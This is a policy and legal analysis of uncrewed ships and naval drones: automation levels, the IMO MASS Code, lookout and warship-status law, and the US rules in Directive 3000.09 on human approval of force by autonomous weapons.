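The vessels will also change after the tests. Each must carry at least two loads the size of 40-foot shipping containers, and crews will be able to swap sensors for other equipment. Someone has to reconsider the degree of automation for each new load, because some loads, such as missiles, can do more harm than others. Some companies are combining one firm's hull with another's autonomy software. *MIL-STD-882E* recommends that developers reassess how much control older software has when they add it to a larger group of systems.

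Some makers would set the level of autonomy by task. In RINA's *Autonomy as a capability multiplier*, an engineer at the software company MarineAI argues that navigation can allow some independent action because it is a bounded problem with established rules, whereas mission decisions need closer supervision. His company sells navigation software, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Bounded problems can still have catastrophic outcomes, as the matrix shows for collision avoidance.

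### Taking the crew off in stages

Commercial owners have often kept a crew aboard while software took over its work. In 2017 the fertiliser company Yara and the technology company Kongsberg announced Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship for a short route on the Norwegian coast. They planned to sail it first with a crew, then by remote control, and to have it ready to run autonomously from 2020. It entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew, and still had one in 2024.

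Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation funds, fitted automated navigation to several kinds of ship. In early 2022 the container ship Suzaku made a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. Software steered for nearly all of the trip, but a crew stayed aboard to take over, so it did not test operating the ship without people.

The Norwegian company Reach Subsea designed its 24-metre Reach Remote vessels from the start to work with nobody aboard. People ashore supervise each vessel and operate the underwater robot it carries. An owner of such a vessel can't remove crew members one at a time, but can still begin with short, escorted trips in calm water.

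Keeping a crew aboard at first gives the owner a record of how often people step in. The count may be too high or too low, because a cautious officer may take over when the software would have coped, and a helpful one may fix a small fault without recording it. Replaying each takeover in a simulator would show what the software was about to do, and give the owner a much better estimate of the 2 percent in the cost example.

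The last stage, removing the final two people, is also the largest. A crew cut from five to two can still put out a fire, clear a blocked filter or take a tow line, mostly just with less help. Once those two leave, nobody is aboard to do these jobs, so good results with a small crew show little about how the ship will perform when it is empty.

### Fixed or adjustable automation

An owner can fix the degree of automation for the whole voyage or let it change along the way. A fixed arrangement is easier to test and to learn, because the operator always has the same job. But it has to suit the worst conditions, so operators may spend quiet days approving turns that the software could safely make alone.

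The level of adjustable automation can change with the workload and the danger. Tate and Cooke suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime to keep their skills and learn the automation's limits. The navy would then also need to practise with the wartime settings, so that crews don't use them for the first time in combat. Tate and Cooke also call for a clear policy on who changes the settings and when, and consider it unsettled how a team should move between them.

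Each change of control risks mode confusion. If control of each boat changed four times a day and people misunderstood one change in 1,000, a single boat would have a misunderstanding about every 250 days, and a fleet of 30 about every eight days. Most would probably do no harm, but the crew of the John S. McCain had only about three minutes to recover from their misunderstanding.

An owner can keep most of the benefit with fewer handovers. The survey boat could switch control at the same buoy on every trip, where the operator expects it, and the old controller could keep steering until the new one confirms. The wind limits for handing control to the operator and returning it to the software also need a gap between them. If both were set at 20 knots, control could pass back and forth every few minutes on a gusty afternoon. Requiring the wind to stay below 15 knots for ten minutes before the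 software takes over again would prevent most of these switches.

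## Who answers for an uncrewed ship under maritime law?

The law is settled on who is responsible for a crewed merchant ship. The master commands the ship, a company runs it and employs the master, and the country where it is registered (the flag state) certifies that ship and crew meet the rules. An uncrewed ship still has an owner and a flag state, but it is less clear where its master should be and whether anyone is keeping a lookout.

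### What the MASS Code covers

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but countries don't have to apply it. Uncrewed merchant ships must still comply with SOLAS and IMO's other binding rules, many of which assume a crew aboard. If a flag state finds such a rule impracticable or insufficient for an autonomous or remotely operated ship, it can approve an alternative under the code and record it on the ship's certificates.

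The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The IMO asks governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. It does not cover warships, other government ships on non-commercial service, or passenger vessels such as the Trondheim ferry. The code applies to each function separately, even with people aboard, so a ship like Suzaku, whose software steered while a crew stood by, could come under it for navigation alone.

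### One master at a time

Under the code, one human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at any given time, however much the software does. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) stresses that the master has this responsibility even when not on board. The master can work from a remote operations centre, and several masters can take turns during a voyage, provided each has time to learn the ship's situation before taking over. Navigation software should not be able to use a voyage plan until the master approves it.

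Under the code, the master should be aboard if anyone else is. This makes sense for a working crew, but it is awkward for trials in which two technicians ride along. It is also hard to reconcile with the code's chapter on search and rescue, under which people picked up by a ship should be able to talk to the remote centre. Read literally, the rule would conflict with such a rescue, which would put people on board without a master. The drafters presumably did not mean to discourage rescues, so a mandatory version needs an exception for them.

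Other people have duties as well.

| Who | Main duties under the code |
|---|---|
| Master | Operate the ship safely, approve the voyage plan, intervene when necessary |
| Remote operator | Carry out assigned tasks, with qualifications at least equal to a seafarer's |
| Company running the ship | Write safety procedures for ship and centre, and document who does what |
| Flag state | Approve the design, tests and staffing, and certify both ship and centre |
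| Software developers and operators | Keep the software open to audit and traceable to them |

A master ashore can be responsible for a ship even when the radio link fails. The ship then carries out a fallback response that other people designed, and the master can only wait. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a machine they barely controlled. The code reduces the risk of masters being blamed in this way by requiring the flag state to review the fallback arrangements beforehand and requiring logs detailed enough to reconstruct what people and software did.

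None of this decides who pays for the damage. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), one country wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability, which does not require a victim to prove fault, for highly autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, which therefore remains a matter for national courts and other treaties. IMO's Legal Committee has a separate programme of work on autonomous ships.

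### What a remote centre has to show

A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) points out that each ship's flag state issues its certificate, so a centre running ships under five flags would answer to five countries. The centre also needs a separate staffing document for each ship and a plan for sharing watches among the ships, which all five countries would have to approve.

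The code's chapter on staffing sets no limit on how many ships one master or operator can supervise. IMO notes, for example, that if a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may need to review its original assumptions. The limit will therefore depend on each flag state's judgement, and the experiments on supervising several vessels provide little evidence to guide it.

Some of the rules for control centres would have helped on USS John S. McCain. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, both the ship and the centre should clearly show which location has control, and the ship should never be left without control during a transfer. If hackers get into a centre, others should have a separate way to cut off its control. The ship then enters a fallback state or comes under another control station, and the compromised centre can reconnect only after someone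 has verified that it is secure.

Before approving a ship, the flag state also needs a risk assessment. It has to cover single failures and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, such as a fire or a cyber attack. The safeguards should mainly be independent of each other, and there should be more of them where the risk is greater. Simulation can cover part of the testing but should not replace full-scale trials. During the trials, the ship can sail on a provisional certificate limited to a stated area and period.

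The assessment is supposed to show that an uncrewed ship is as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be. This aim is reasonable but difficult to check without reliable accident rates for both kinds of ship. The code leaves the applicant and the flag state to agree on the criteria. Two flag states could therefore approve similar ships on very different evidence, and owners could choose the less demanding state.

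### When the rules become binding

Plans for a mandatory code have slipped by four years. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported that IMO aimed to adopt the voluntary version in late 2024 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. IMO now plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. At the May 2026 session, several delegations called this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept the dates but accepted that it might have to revisit them.

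In the meantime, an "experience-building phase" is meant to show how the voluntary code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May. The committee deferred the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared database to its December 2026 session.

The template will largely determine what IMO can learn. It should cover accidents, the hours each function ran, the conditions, and every occasion when a person took over. Several delegations wanted reporting that was not too burdensome, and developing countries have fewer specialists to do it, but a ship's software can record hours and takeovers automatically.

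DNV notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before finishing this phase, so the rules could become binding before much of the evidence is available. Delaying the code has drawbacks too, because ships are already sailing under voluntary rules that each country can apply differently.

### Can any function be fully autonomous?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis for the Centre for International Law in Singapore, argues that the code defines an autonomous function as one that runs without human intervention, but undercuts this definition by also requiring human oversight and control. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She also finds it unclear whether people must run a remote centre or whether it could be automatic, with computers ashore and aboard communicating by themselves. An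 automatic centre would contradict IMO's claim that people are at the core of the operation, but if people must run the centre, the ship may not really be autonomous.

Friedman was working from a draft, and the adopted text resolves part of this. Under that text, equipment is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". This definition describes what the equipment can do, so equipment can meet it even while someone is watching. For example, an operator on the loop can watch a collision-avoidance program choose every turn of a voyage without ever intervening.

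The adopted text also makes it fairly clear that a remote centre needs people. A remote operator is "a qualified person", and every centre should have enough qualified staff. Software can still do some of the work, because the code allows either a human or a program to carry out a function, aboard or ashore. Remote operators can fill the required posts, so Friedman's reading of the draft as requiring a minimum crew aboard seems too strict for the adopted text.

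Her objection is harder to answer when applied to the whole ship. The responsible operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the task. In the Trondheim experiment, even people already watching often failed to do this. A flag state that read this provision literally could hardly approve a ship that depends on quick takeovers, while one that read it loosely might accept an operator on call. The code requires an "appropriate and effective" watch, but does not specify whether someone must look at the screen throughout.

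Friedman also points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines pollution as something people do, so a spill caused by software might not count. This worry seems exaggerated, because the definition covers substances that people introduce "directly or indirectly", and people fuel the ship and send it to sea. Her concern is stronger for coastal waters, where foreign ships have a right of innocent passage but lose it if they collect information to the prejudice of the coastal state's security. An autonomous ship records its surroundings to navigate, and a coastal state may suspect that the recordings have another purpose.

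### Can a camera keep a lookout?

The collision regulations already bind uncrewed vessels, including naval ones and boats far too small for the MASS Code. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. Under Rule 2, owners, masters and crews remain answerable if they neglect a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires. It also allows departures from the other rules to avoid immediate danger.

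On a strict reading, these rules require a person. Rule 5 lists sight and hearing, which are human senses, separately from other available means such as radar, so a camera would supplement a human lookout rather than replace one. The ordinary practice of seamen also seems to require a seaman, who might notice that a fishing boat is about to haul its nets and give it more room than the rules demand. The lookouts on Royal Majesty showed what a person can add when they saw signs of danger missing from the navigation display.

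The other reading starts from the purpose of the lookout. Rule 5 requires the vessel to keep a lookout but does not specify where the lookout must be, or that it must be human. SOLAS already requires microphones on ships with fully enclosed bridges so that officers can hear other ships' signals, which suggests that listening electronically counts as part of a lookout. A thermal camera may detect a swimmer at night whom no human lookout would see. On this reading, Rule 2 sets a standard of care, which an owner meets if the vessel does what a good seaman would have done.

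The two readings differ little when a person ashore watches live video and listens to the microphones. That person is using sight and hearing, so the dispute is mainly over whether the picture and sound are good enough. The readings differ much more when software watches alone. The MASS Code supports the functional reading to some extent, because it provides for navigation software that monitors and analyses the surroundings itself. But it also requires ships to comply with the collision regulations, and a voluntary code cannot amend a treaty.

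A remote lookout can also keep watch only while the link works. A navy that expects jamming therefore relies on the functional reading, even if it assigns someone to watch every boat. It would need evidence that the sensors and software are at least as good as a lookout. For example, a motorboat under 12 metres must carry a white light visible at 2 nautical miles. If two vessels are closing at 20 knots, a lookout who sees the light at that distance has six minutes to act, while a camera system that recognises it only at half a nautical mile leaves 90 seconds. An owner could compare the two on crewed voyages by recording when the lookout and the software each first report every vessel.

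### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. An uncrewed ship can easily meet the requirements on ownership and markings, but lawyers disagree about whether it can meet those on command and crew.

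Whether an uncrewed vessel meets the definition of a warship matters less for immunity than for rights in war. On the high seas, a warship is completely immune from the jurisdiction of other countries, so they cannot lawfully board or seize it in peacetime. Article 96 gives the same immunity to any ship that a state owns or operates and uses only on government non-commercial service, and it does not mention a commander or crew. In war, however, states have traditionally reserved certain rights for warships, such as capturing enemy merchant ships. Weapons law and policy separately govern who may order an uncrewed vessel to fire.

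The United States has not joined UNCLOS but accepts these provisions as customary law. The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* treats USVs used exclusively on government non-commercial service as immune, whatever the status of the ship that launched them. Some American naval lawyers also argue that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship, because Article 29 requires a commander and a crew under armed forces discipline but does not require them to be aboard.

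Critics reply that a ship "manned by a crew" ordinarily has people in it. They can also cite the definition's origin in a 1907 convention on converting merchant ships into warships. Governments insisted on a responsible officer and disciplined sailors to prevent a return to privateering, in which private ships attacked enemy trade. A crew steering by radio arguably still serves that purpose, but this is harder to argue for a boat that runs on its own software for weeks with no link. Some critics also doubt that the smallest drones are ships, because UNCLOS does not define the word. If they are only equipment, their owner would have to claim immunity for them as government property.

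The case for immunity is therefore stronger than the case for warship status, but the claim under Article 96 would be much weaker if a contractor's vessel working for the Navy also did commercial jobs, or if the government did not really direct it. The American position would also protect other countries' drones. A government that wants this protection has to admit that the drone is its own, which nobody did for the armed boat near Romania's gas platform.

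A government may have to pay for damage its ships cause even if those ships are immune from seizure. Under UNCLOS, a flag state is internationally responsible for damage its warships cause by breaking a coastal state's rules. The US Public Vessels Act allows people to sue the US government over damage caused by its vessels.

### Iran and the Saildrones

Iran tested the American position twice in 2022. The US Navy was using Saildrone Explorers, wind-driven boats about 23 feet long with cameras and other sensors, to watch shipping around the Middle East. On 29 August, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard began towing one in the Gulf. A US patrol ship and a helicopter pursued the ship, and the Iranians released the drone about four hours later. On 1 September, the Iranian frigate Jamaran took two more from the Red Sea. Two American destroyers responded, and Iran returned the drones the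 next day without their cameras, according to the US Navy.

The Navy described the first drone as US government property in international waters. Iranian state television said that the drones in the Red Sea had endangered shipping and that the frigate had picked them up to prevent an accident. The Navy denied that they were a danger.

If the drones were on government service, as the Navy maintained, Iran had no right to take them even if they were a hazard. It could have warned nearby ships and complained to Washington. Iran's best defence is that a small boat with nobody aboard or answering the radio can look abandoned, and that sailors remove floating hazards. This might excuse picking up a drone by mistake, but it does not explain keeping two overnight or removing their cameras.

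The seizures are still weak evidence about the law. Iran has signed UNCLOS but not ratified it, so both countries were relying on customary law, which depends on what states do and whether they believe the law requires it. Iran returned the drones, but American warships were close by, and it may only have wanted to avoid a fight. China had also taken a US Navy underwater glider from the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", while China said it had acted to protect passing ships. Neither Iran nor China publicly justified its actions by arguing that a vessel without a crew loses its immunity, and the United States did not need to claim that any of these drones was a warship.

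Both governments cited safety at sea to justify themselves, so a navy's best protection is to give them fewer safety grounds to cite. It can mark each drone clearly, have someone answer the radio for it and, when the mission allows, broadcast its identity and position. Records of what the drone's sensors detected would help rebut a claim that it was not keeping a lookout. The navy could also adopt the MASS Code's rule that a ship has only one master at a time, and log which commissioned officer is in command of each drone. This would strengthen any later claim that the drone was a warship.

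## Who must approve the use of force by an uncrewed vessel?

An officer can command an uncrewed vessel without deciding every time it fires. For the US Navy, the main limits on what the machine may decide are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive mostly controls which weapons the department may develop and deploy, and it does not require a person to approve every shot. Commanders then decide when to use those weapons, within the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire.

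### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers armed vessels but not unarmed ones, so it did not apply to Seahawk as delivered. It classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though software may find them, track them and time the shot. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is "operator-supervised", with a person "on the loop", if it is designed to let operators stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

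A specific group of targets can be a particular flotilla, but not a type of ship. If an operator orders a boat to attack three patrol craft that have just left port, the weapon is semi-autonomous even if software picks which to hit first. An order to attack any patrol craft of that type would make the weapon autonomous.

Both kinds must let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also points out. A captain who turns on an automatic gun for an hour has decided to allow it to fire during that time, but has not judged each shot. Some vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers everything from guns to homing missiles. But someone has to set the level for each weapon, and outsiders can't check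 a decision that the Pentagon doesn't publish.

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They need good evidence that it will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or prompt the operator for instructions. Displays must make clear which actions the system will take and which it leaves to the operator. After the first operational tests, developers must test that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and human error, so a faultless trial with a clear radio link would not be enough.

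### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They check the design, the tests, the training and a legal review.

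The directive calls for both reviews if the department develops a weapon and then fields it. That suggests an armed vessel bought ready-made might get only the second review. A prototype counts as fielded once it goes on operations. The officials must also review a weapon again if changes to its software, mission, surroundings or targets take it substantially outside what they approved. For example, a vessel approved to shoot down drones in mid-ocean would need another review before using the same software to shoot at boats in the Strait of Hormuz.

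Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against equipment ("materiel targets"), in attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets

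Applied to an uncrewed vessel, the text seems to give these results.

| What the vessel does | Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires a missile at a frigate that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Searches an area and attacks any frigate of one class | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots at missiles aimed at it, while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| Does the same by design when nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
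| Jams an approaching drone without asking | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |

A weapon exempt from senior review still needs testing, legal review and the appropriate level of human judgement. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require someone to document why it is exempt. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if a service asks. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review.

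It is hard to tell how often the review has stopped or changed a weapon. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional report quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems. There may be no known cases because developers avoided autonomous weapons, because they used the exemptions, or because the reviews were secret. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

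### The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels

The 2012 version of the directive exempted the defence of crewed ships but not of uncrewed ones. The 2023 version added an exemption for uncrewed vessels. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, it does not limit the weapon to local defence or to countering time-critical or saturation attacks. The weapon only has to be supervised by an operator, engage materiel targets and be defending the vessel.

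This is backwards if automatic fire is meant to save lives, because an empty vessel has no sailors to protect. The department ordinarily uses "materiel" to mean military equipment, and the directive does not exclude equipment with people in it. Read literally, the directive would let a navy skip the three officials' review for a gun that fires by itself at armed speedboats approaching an empty vessel, as long as an operator could stop the gun.

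An empty vessel may need protection from slow threats as well as fast ones, because it has nobody aboard to repel boarders, but a slow threat usually leaves time to ask a person for approval. The Pentagon could fix the wording by copying the limits on speed and numbers from the exemption for crewed ships.

The exemption also depends on operator supervision. If a vessel is designed to keep firing after it loses its radio link, nobody can stop it once the link drops, so it is hard to call it operator-supervised. The Navy would then need senior approval, or would have to make the weapon stop when it loses the link. The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits this rule, but a weapon designed to choose new targets would not meet its definition of semi-autonomous.

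The directive also does not limit how many vessels one operator may supervise. If six vessels come under attack at the same time and the operator needs 10 seconds to check each one, the operator will finish the last check after a minute. By then the first five vessels may have fired several more times.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The doctrine sets out how US forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document in June, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

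The passages come from a chapter on the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It therefore indicates what the Pentagon expects to do, but does not authorise any vessel to fire. It did not need to overturn the directive, which since 2012 has allowed weapons that act under human monitoring.

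Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes current practice, which the directive does not guarantee will continue. It is also hard to reconcile with Aegis and Patriot, which can fire automatically if their crews allow it, unless the official meant only newer AI and not the older software in those systems. The statement also does not define critical decisions, so it might cover the decision to turn on an automatic defence but not each shot that follows.

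President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring it to review the directive every year after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Cutting testing would be riskier than speeding up senior review. A quicker review might lose some scrutiny, but less testing would take away evidence that both reviewers and commanders rely on.

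NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the revision was due in early September, and the 90-day period from the signing ended on 3 September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the revision as still pending on 24 July. No revised text seems to have become public since then. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Without the text, nobody outside the department can tell whether the exemption for uncrewed vessels has changed.

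Congress may set its own rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. The draft would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, and to record how they selected targets. A central database would collect failures and near misses. This would be especially useful at sea, where it is hard to tell from published accidents how often people caught a mistake in time. A jammed vessel would struggle to meet the requirement for manual control, unless holding fire and waiting for a link counts as a fail-safe.

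The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The draft's rules will bind the department only if the final act includes them. They closely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, after his party won the Senate. If the final act leaves the rules out, he could try again then.

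A new organisation may also decide how the military uses armed drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered work on drones together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and initial operations to begin by 1 October 2027.

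For now the command "remains a concept", according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The 2023 directive makes the military departments and Special Operations Command responsible for testing their autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. A new command that bought its own weapons would need the same duties. Otherwise a command created to deploy drones quickly could argue that another organisation was responsible for submitting them for review.

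### Britain, Ukraine and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy is about as flexible as the American one. It requires human involvement appropriate to the circumstances whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, according to *Βρετανία* (2026), an article in the Greek publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος about Financial Times reporting. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the person out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. He said this did not contradict the policy.

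Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering lifting a requirement that people always choose targets. If the 2022 policy requires only appropriate human involvement, it never contained so strict a rule, which would explain why Carns saw no contradiction. Britain has since changed government, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

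Ukraine has gone further in practice. Semafor reports that Ukrainian drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators. One model, the Saker Scout, recognises and attacks categories of military target set in advance. The American definitions would class it as autonomous, because a category is not a specific group of targets.

No treaty specifies who must approve the use of force by an uncrewed vessel. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

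Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them, and that delegates replaced "negotiate" with "develop" after objections. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 countries in favour. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such rules could probably still allow automatic defence against missiles, but they might not allow a gun that fired by itself at people in boats.

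### Should force at sea be easier to delegate?

Some features of naval war favour letting an uncrewed vessel fire without human approval. Far from land there are few civilians to hit by mistake, and a warship is larger and easier to recognise than a soldier in a street. Missiles can arrive before anyone ashore has time to assess the threat. An enemy can also jam the communications link, which stops a remote operator from approving the use of force.

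The argument from open water holds where there are few other ships, but navies also fight in the Red Sea, the Gulf and the Black Sea, among tankers, ferries and fishing boats. Many of these vessels return only a weak radar echo or broadcast no identity. Uncrewed vessels may spend much of their time in these waters, because commanders least want to risk a crew there. Even a ship that is clearly a warship may be neutral, since several navies often sail ships of the same class.

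Jamming creates risks whether or not a vessel needs live human approval to fire. If the vessel holds fire whenever it loses its link, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Letting it fire on its own when the link drops gives the enemy some control over when that happens, and the enemy could start jamming as a ferry passes. The enemy may also fake satellite positioning signals, so the vessel might be acting alone with the wrong position. A commander can reduce both risks by giving the vessel permission in advance that covers one area, a few hours and a narrow class of target. When the permission expires, the vessel stops firing, whether or not the link is back.

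The risk of escalation is the strongest reason to keep a person involved in peacetime. When an Iranian ship took a Saildrone in tow in August 2022, American sailors followed the ship and recovered the drone within hours without firing. A drone that had automatically defended itself might have killed Iranian sailors to save a 23-foot boat, leaving the two governments with a much worse dispute. A person can also make that mistake, but can first ask a superior what the government wants.

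### Defence against a missile

Automatic fire is easiest to justify against a missile, because people may have no time to approve each shot. A commander can instead set the area and hours in which the weapon may fire and the speeds and heights of the targets it may fire at, and an operator can watch it and stop it.

How wide those limits should be depends on what the vessel is protecting. If it defends only itself, it should not fire at anything that might be a crewed aircraft. If it carries missiles to protect an aircraft carrier with thousands of people aboard, waiting too long to fire could kill many of them. The exemption for crewed ships also covers missiles carried this way, because it includes "networked defense", in which the weapon can be on another vessel.

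Wider limits also increase the danger to friendly jets returning to the carrier, like the one USS Gettysburg shot down. The carrier's crew knows when its aircraft are due, so someone aboard should control permission to fire and withdraw it while the aircraft land.

### Attack on an identified warship

A person can usually approve an uncrewed vessel's target in advance. Suppose an operator identifies an enemy frigate from several sources and orders an uncrewed boat to attack it. The order makes the attack semi-autonomous, and the boat can complete it without a link to the operator. The operator makes the same legal and moral judgement as an officer does before firing a homing missile from a crewed ship.

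But the frigate moves while the boat is travelling. At 25 knots, the frigate can go 1.25 nautical miles in three minutes, so it must be within a circle of about 5 square miles. After 30 minutes, the circle covers about 490 square miles. In waters with one other ship per 50 square miles, the boat would find an average of 0.1 other ships in the smaller circle and nearly 10 in the larger one. In an ocean with one other ship per 5,000 square miles, even the larger circle would contain an average of only 0.1.

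An approval can therefore last much longer in open ocean than in a strait. The limit should depend on how long ago the last good sighting was, how heavy the traffic is and how well the boat can tell the frigate from other ships. If the boat can't find the frigate before the approval expires, it should break off, as the directive requires of a weapon that can't finish within its commander's intended time and area.

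An order to search an area for any enemy frigate is riskier, because no person has seen the particular ship. A commander might accept that risk during a major war, in an area that merchant ships have left. But while the boat is out of contact, a ceasefire may begin, or the frigate may surrender or be picking up survivors. A crew might notice some of this, but the boat can respond only to signs that its designers anticipated. So the order also needs an expiry time, even if no civilian ship is within a hundred miles.

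### Stopping an unknown boat

A boat that approaches an uncrewed vessel and ignores radio calls could be carrying an attacker, a thief or a curious fishing crew. An operator has more time to decide how to respond than with a missile. At 30 knots, a boat first seen 3 nautical miles away takes six minutes to arrive, which is enough for the operator to look through the cameras, call on the radio and ask a superior. Meanwhile, the vessel can turn away to gain a little more time.

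The vessel does not need to decide by itself in this case while the link works. It can use lights, a loudspeaker and recorded warnings automatically, because a mistaken warning does little harm. A person should approve each use of lethal force, which is a stricter rule than the directive imposes. A boat's failure to reply is poor evidence of hostile intent, because many small boats carry no suitable radio. The crew of the Vincennes misread an airliner's silence as a sign of hostile intent.

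The hardest case is a small boat packed with explosives. If it has no crew, destroying it kills nobody, but at night a camera may not be able to show that nobody is under the canopy. If the boat is heading for a crewed warship, that ship's crew can see the threat and decide for themselves whether to fire, and they may have good reason to. If it is heading only for the uncrewed vessel, and that vessel has lost its link to its operators, the vessel should try to escape without firing, even if it is then hit or captured. A navy can prepare for that by having the vessel erase its codes and software, and by keeping weapons it can't risk losing off vessels that sail alone among civilian boats.

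## Where do independent checks belong in a navy?

The people who judge whether an uncrewed vessel is ready are often under pressure to deploy it. An independent check gives part of that judgement to someone who can refuse to approve deployment, and whose budget and promotion don't depend on the person they refuse. Independence is a matter of degree, because everyone in a navy eventually answers to the same minister.

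The table follows a US Navy USV from the first requirement to the investigation of an accident.

| Stage | Who decides | Who can refuse or disagree | Does the second depend on the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Navy leaders and the executive in charge of robotic systems | Congress, by withholding money or setting conditions | No |
| Design | The company that builds the vessel | The Navy's engineers, if the contract calls for their approval | Not on the company, but their own service wants the vessel |
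| Test | The Navy's programme office and testers | The Pentagon's test office, for programmes on its list | Not on the Navy, but the defence secretary sets its staffing |
| Fielding | Navy and fleet leaders | Senior Pentagon officials, for some autonomous weapons | Partly, since all of them answer to the secretary |
| Daily command | The commander of the vessel's division | Operators and technicians, by objecting | Yes, they work for the commander |
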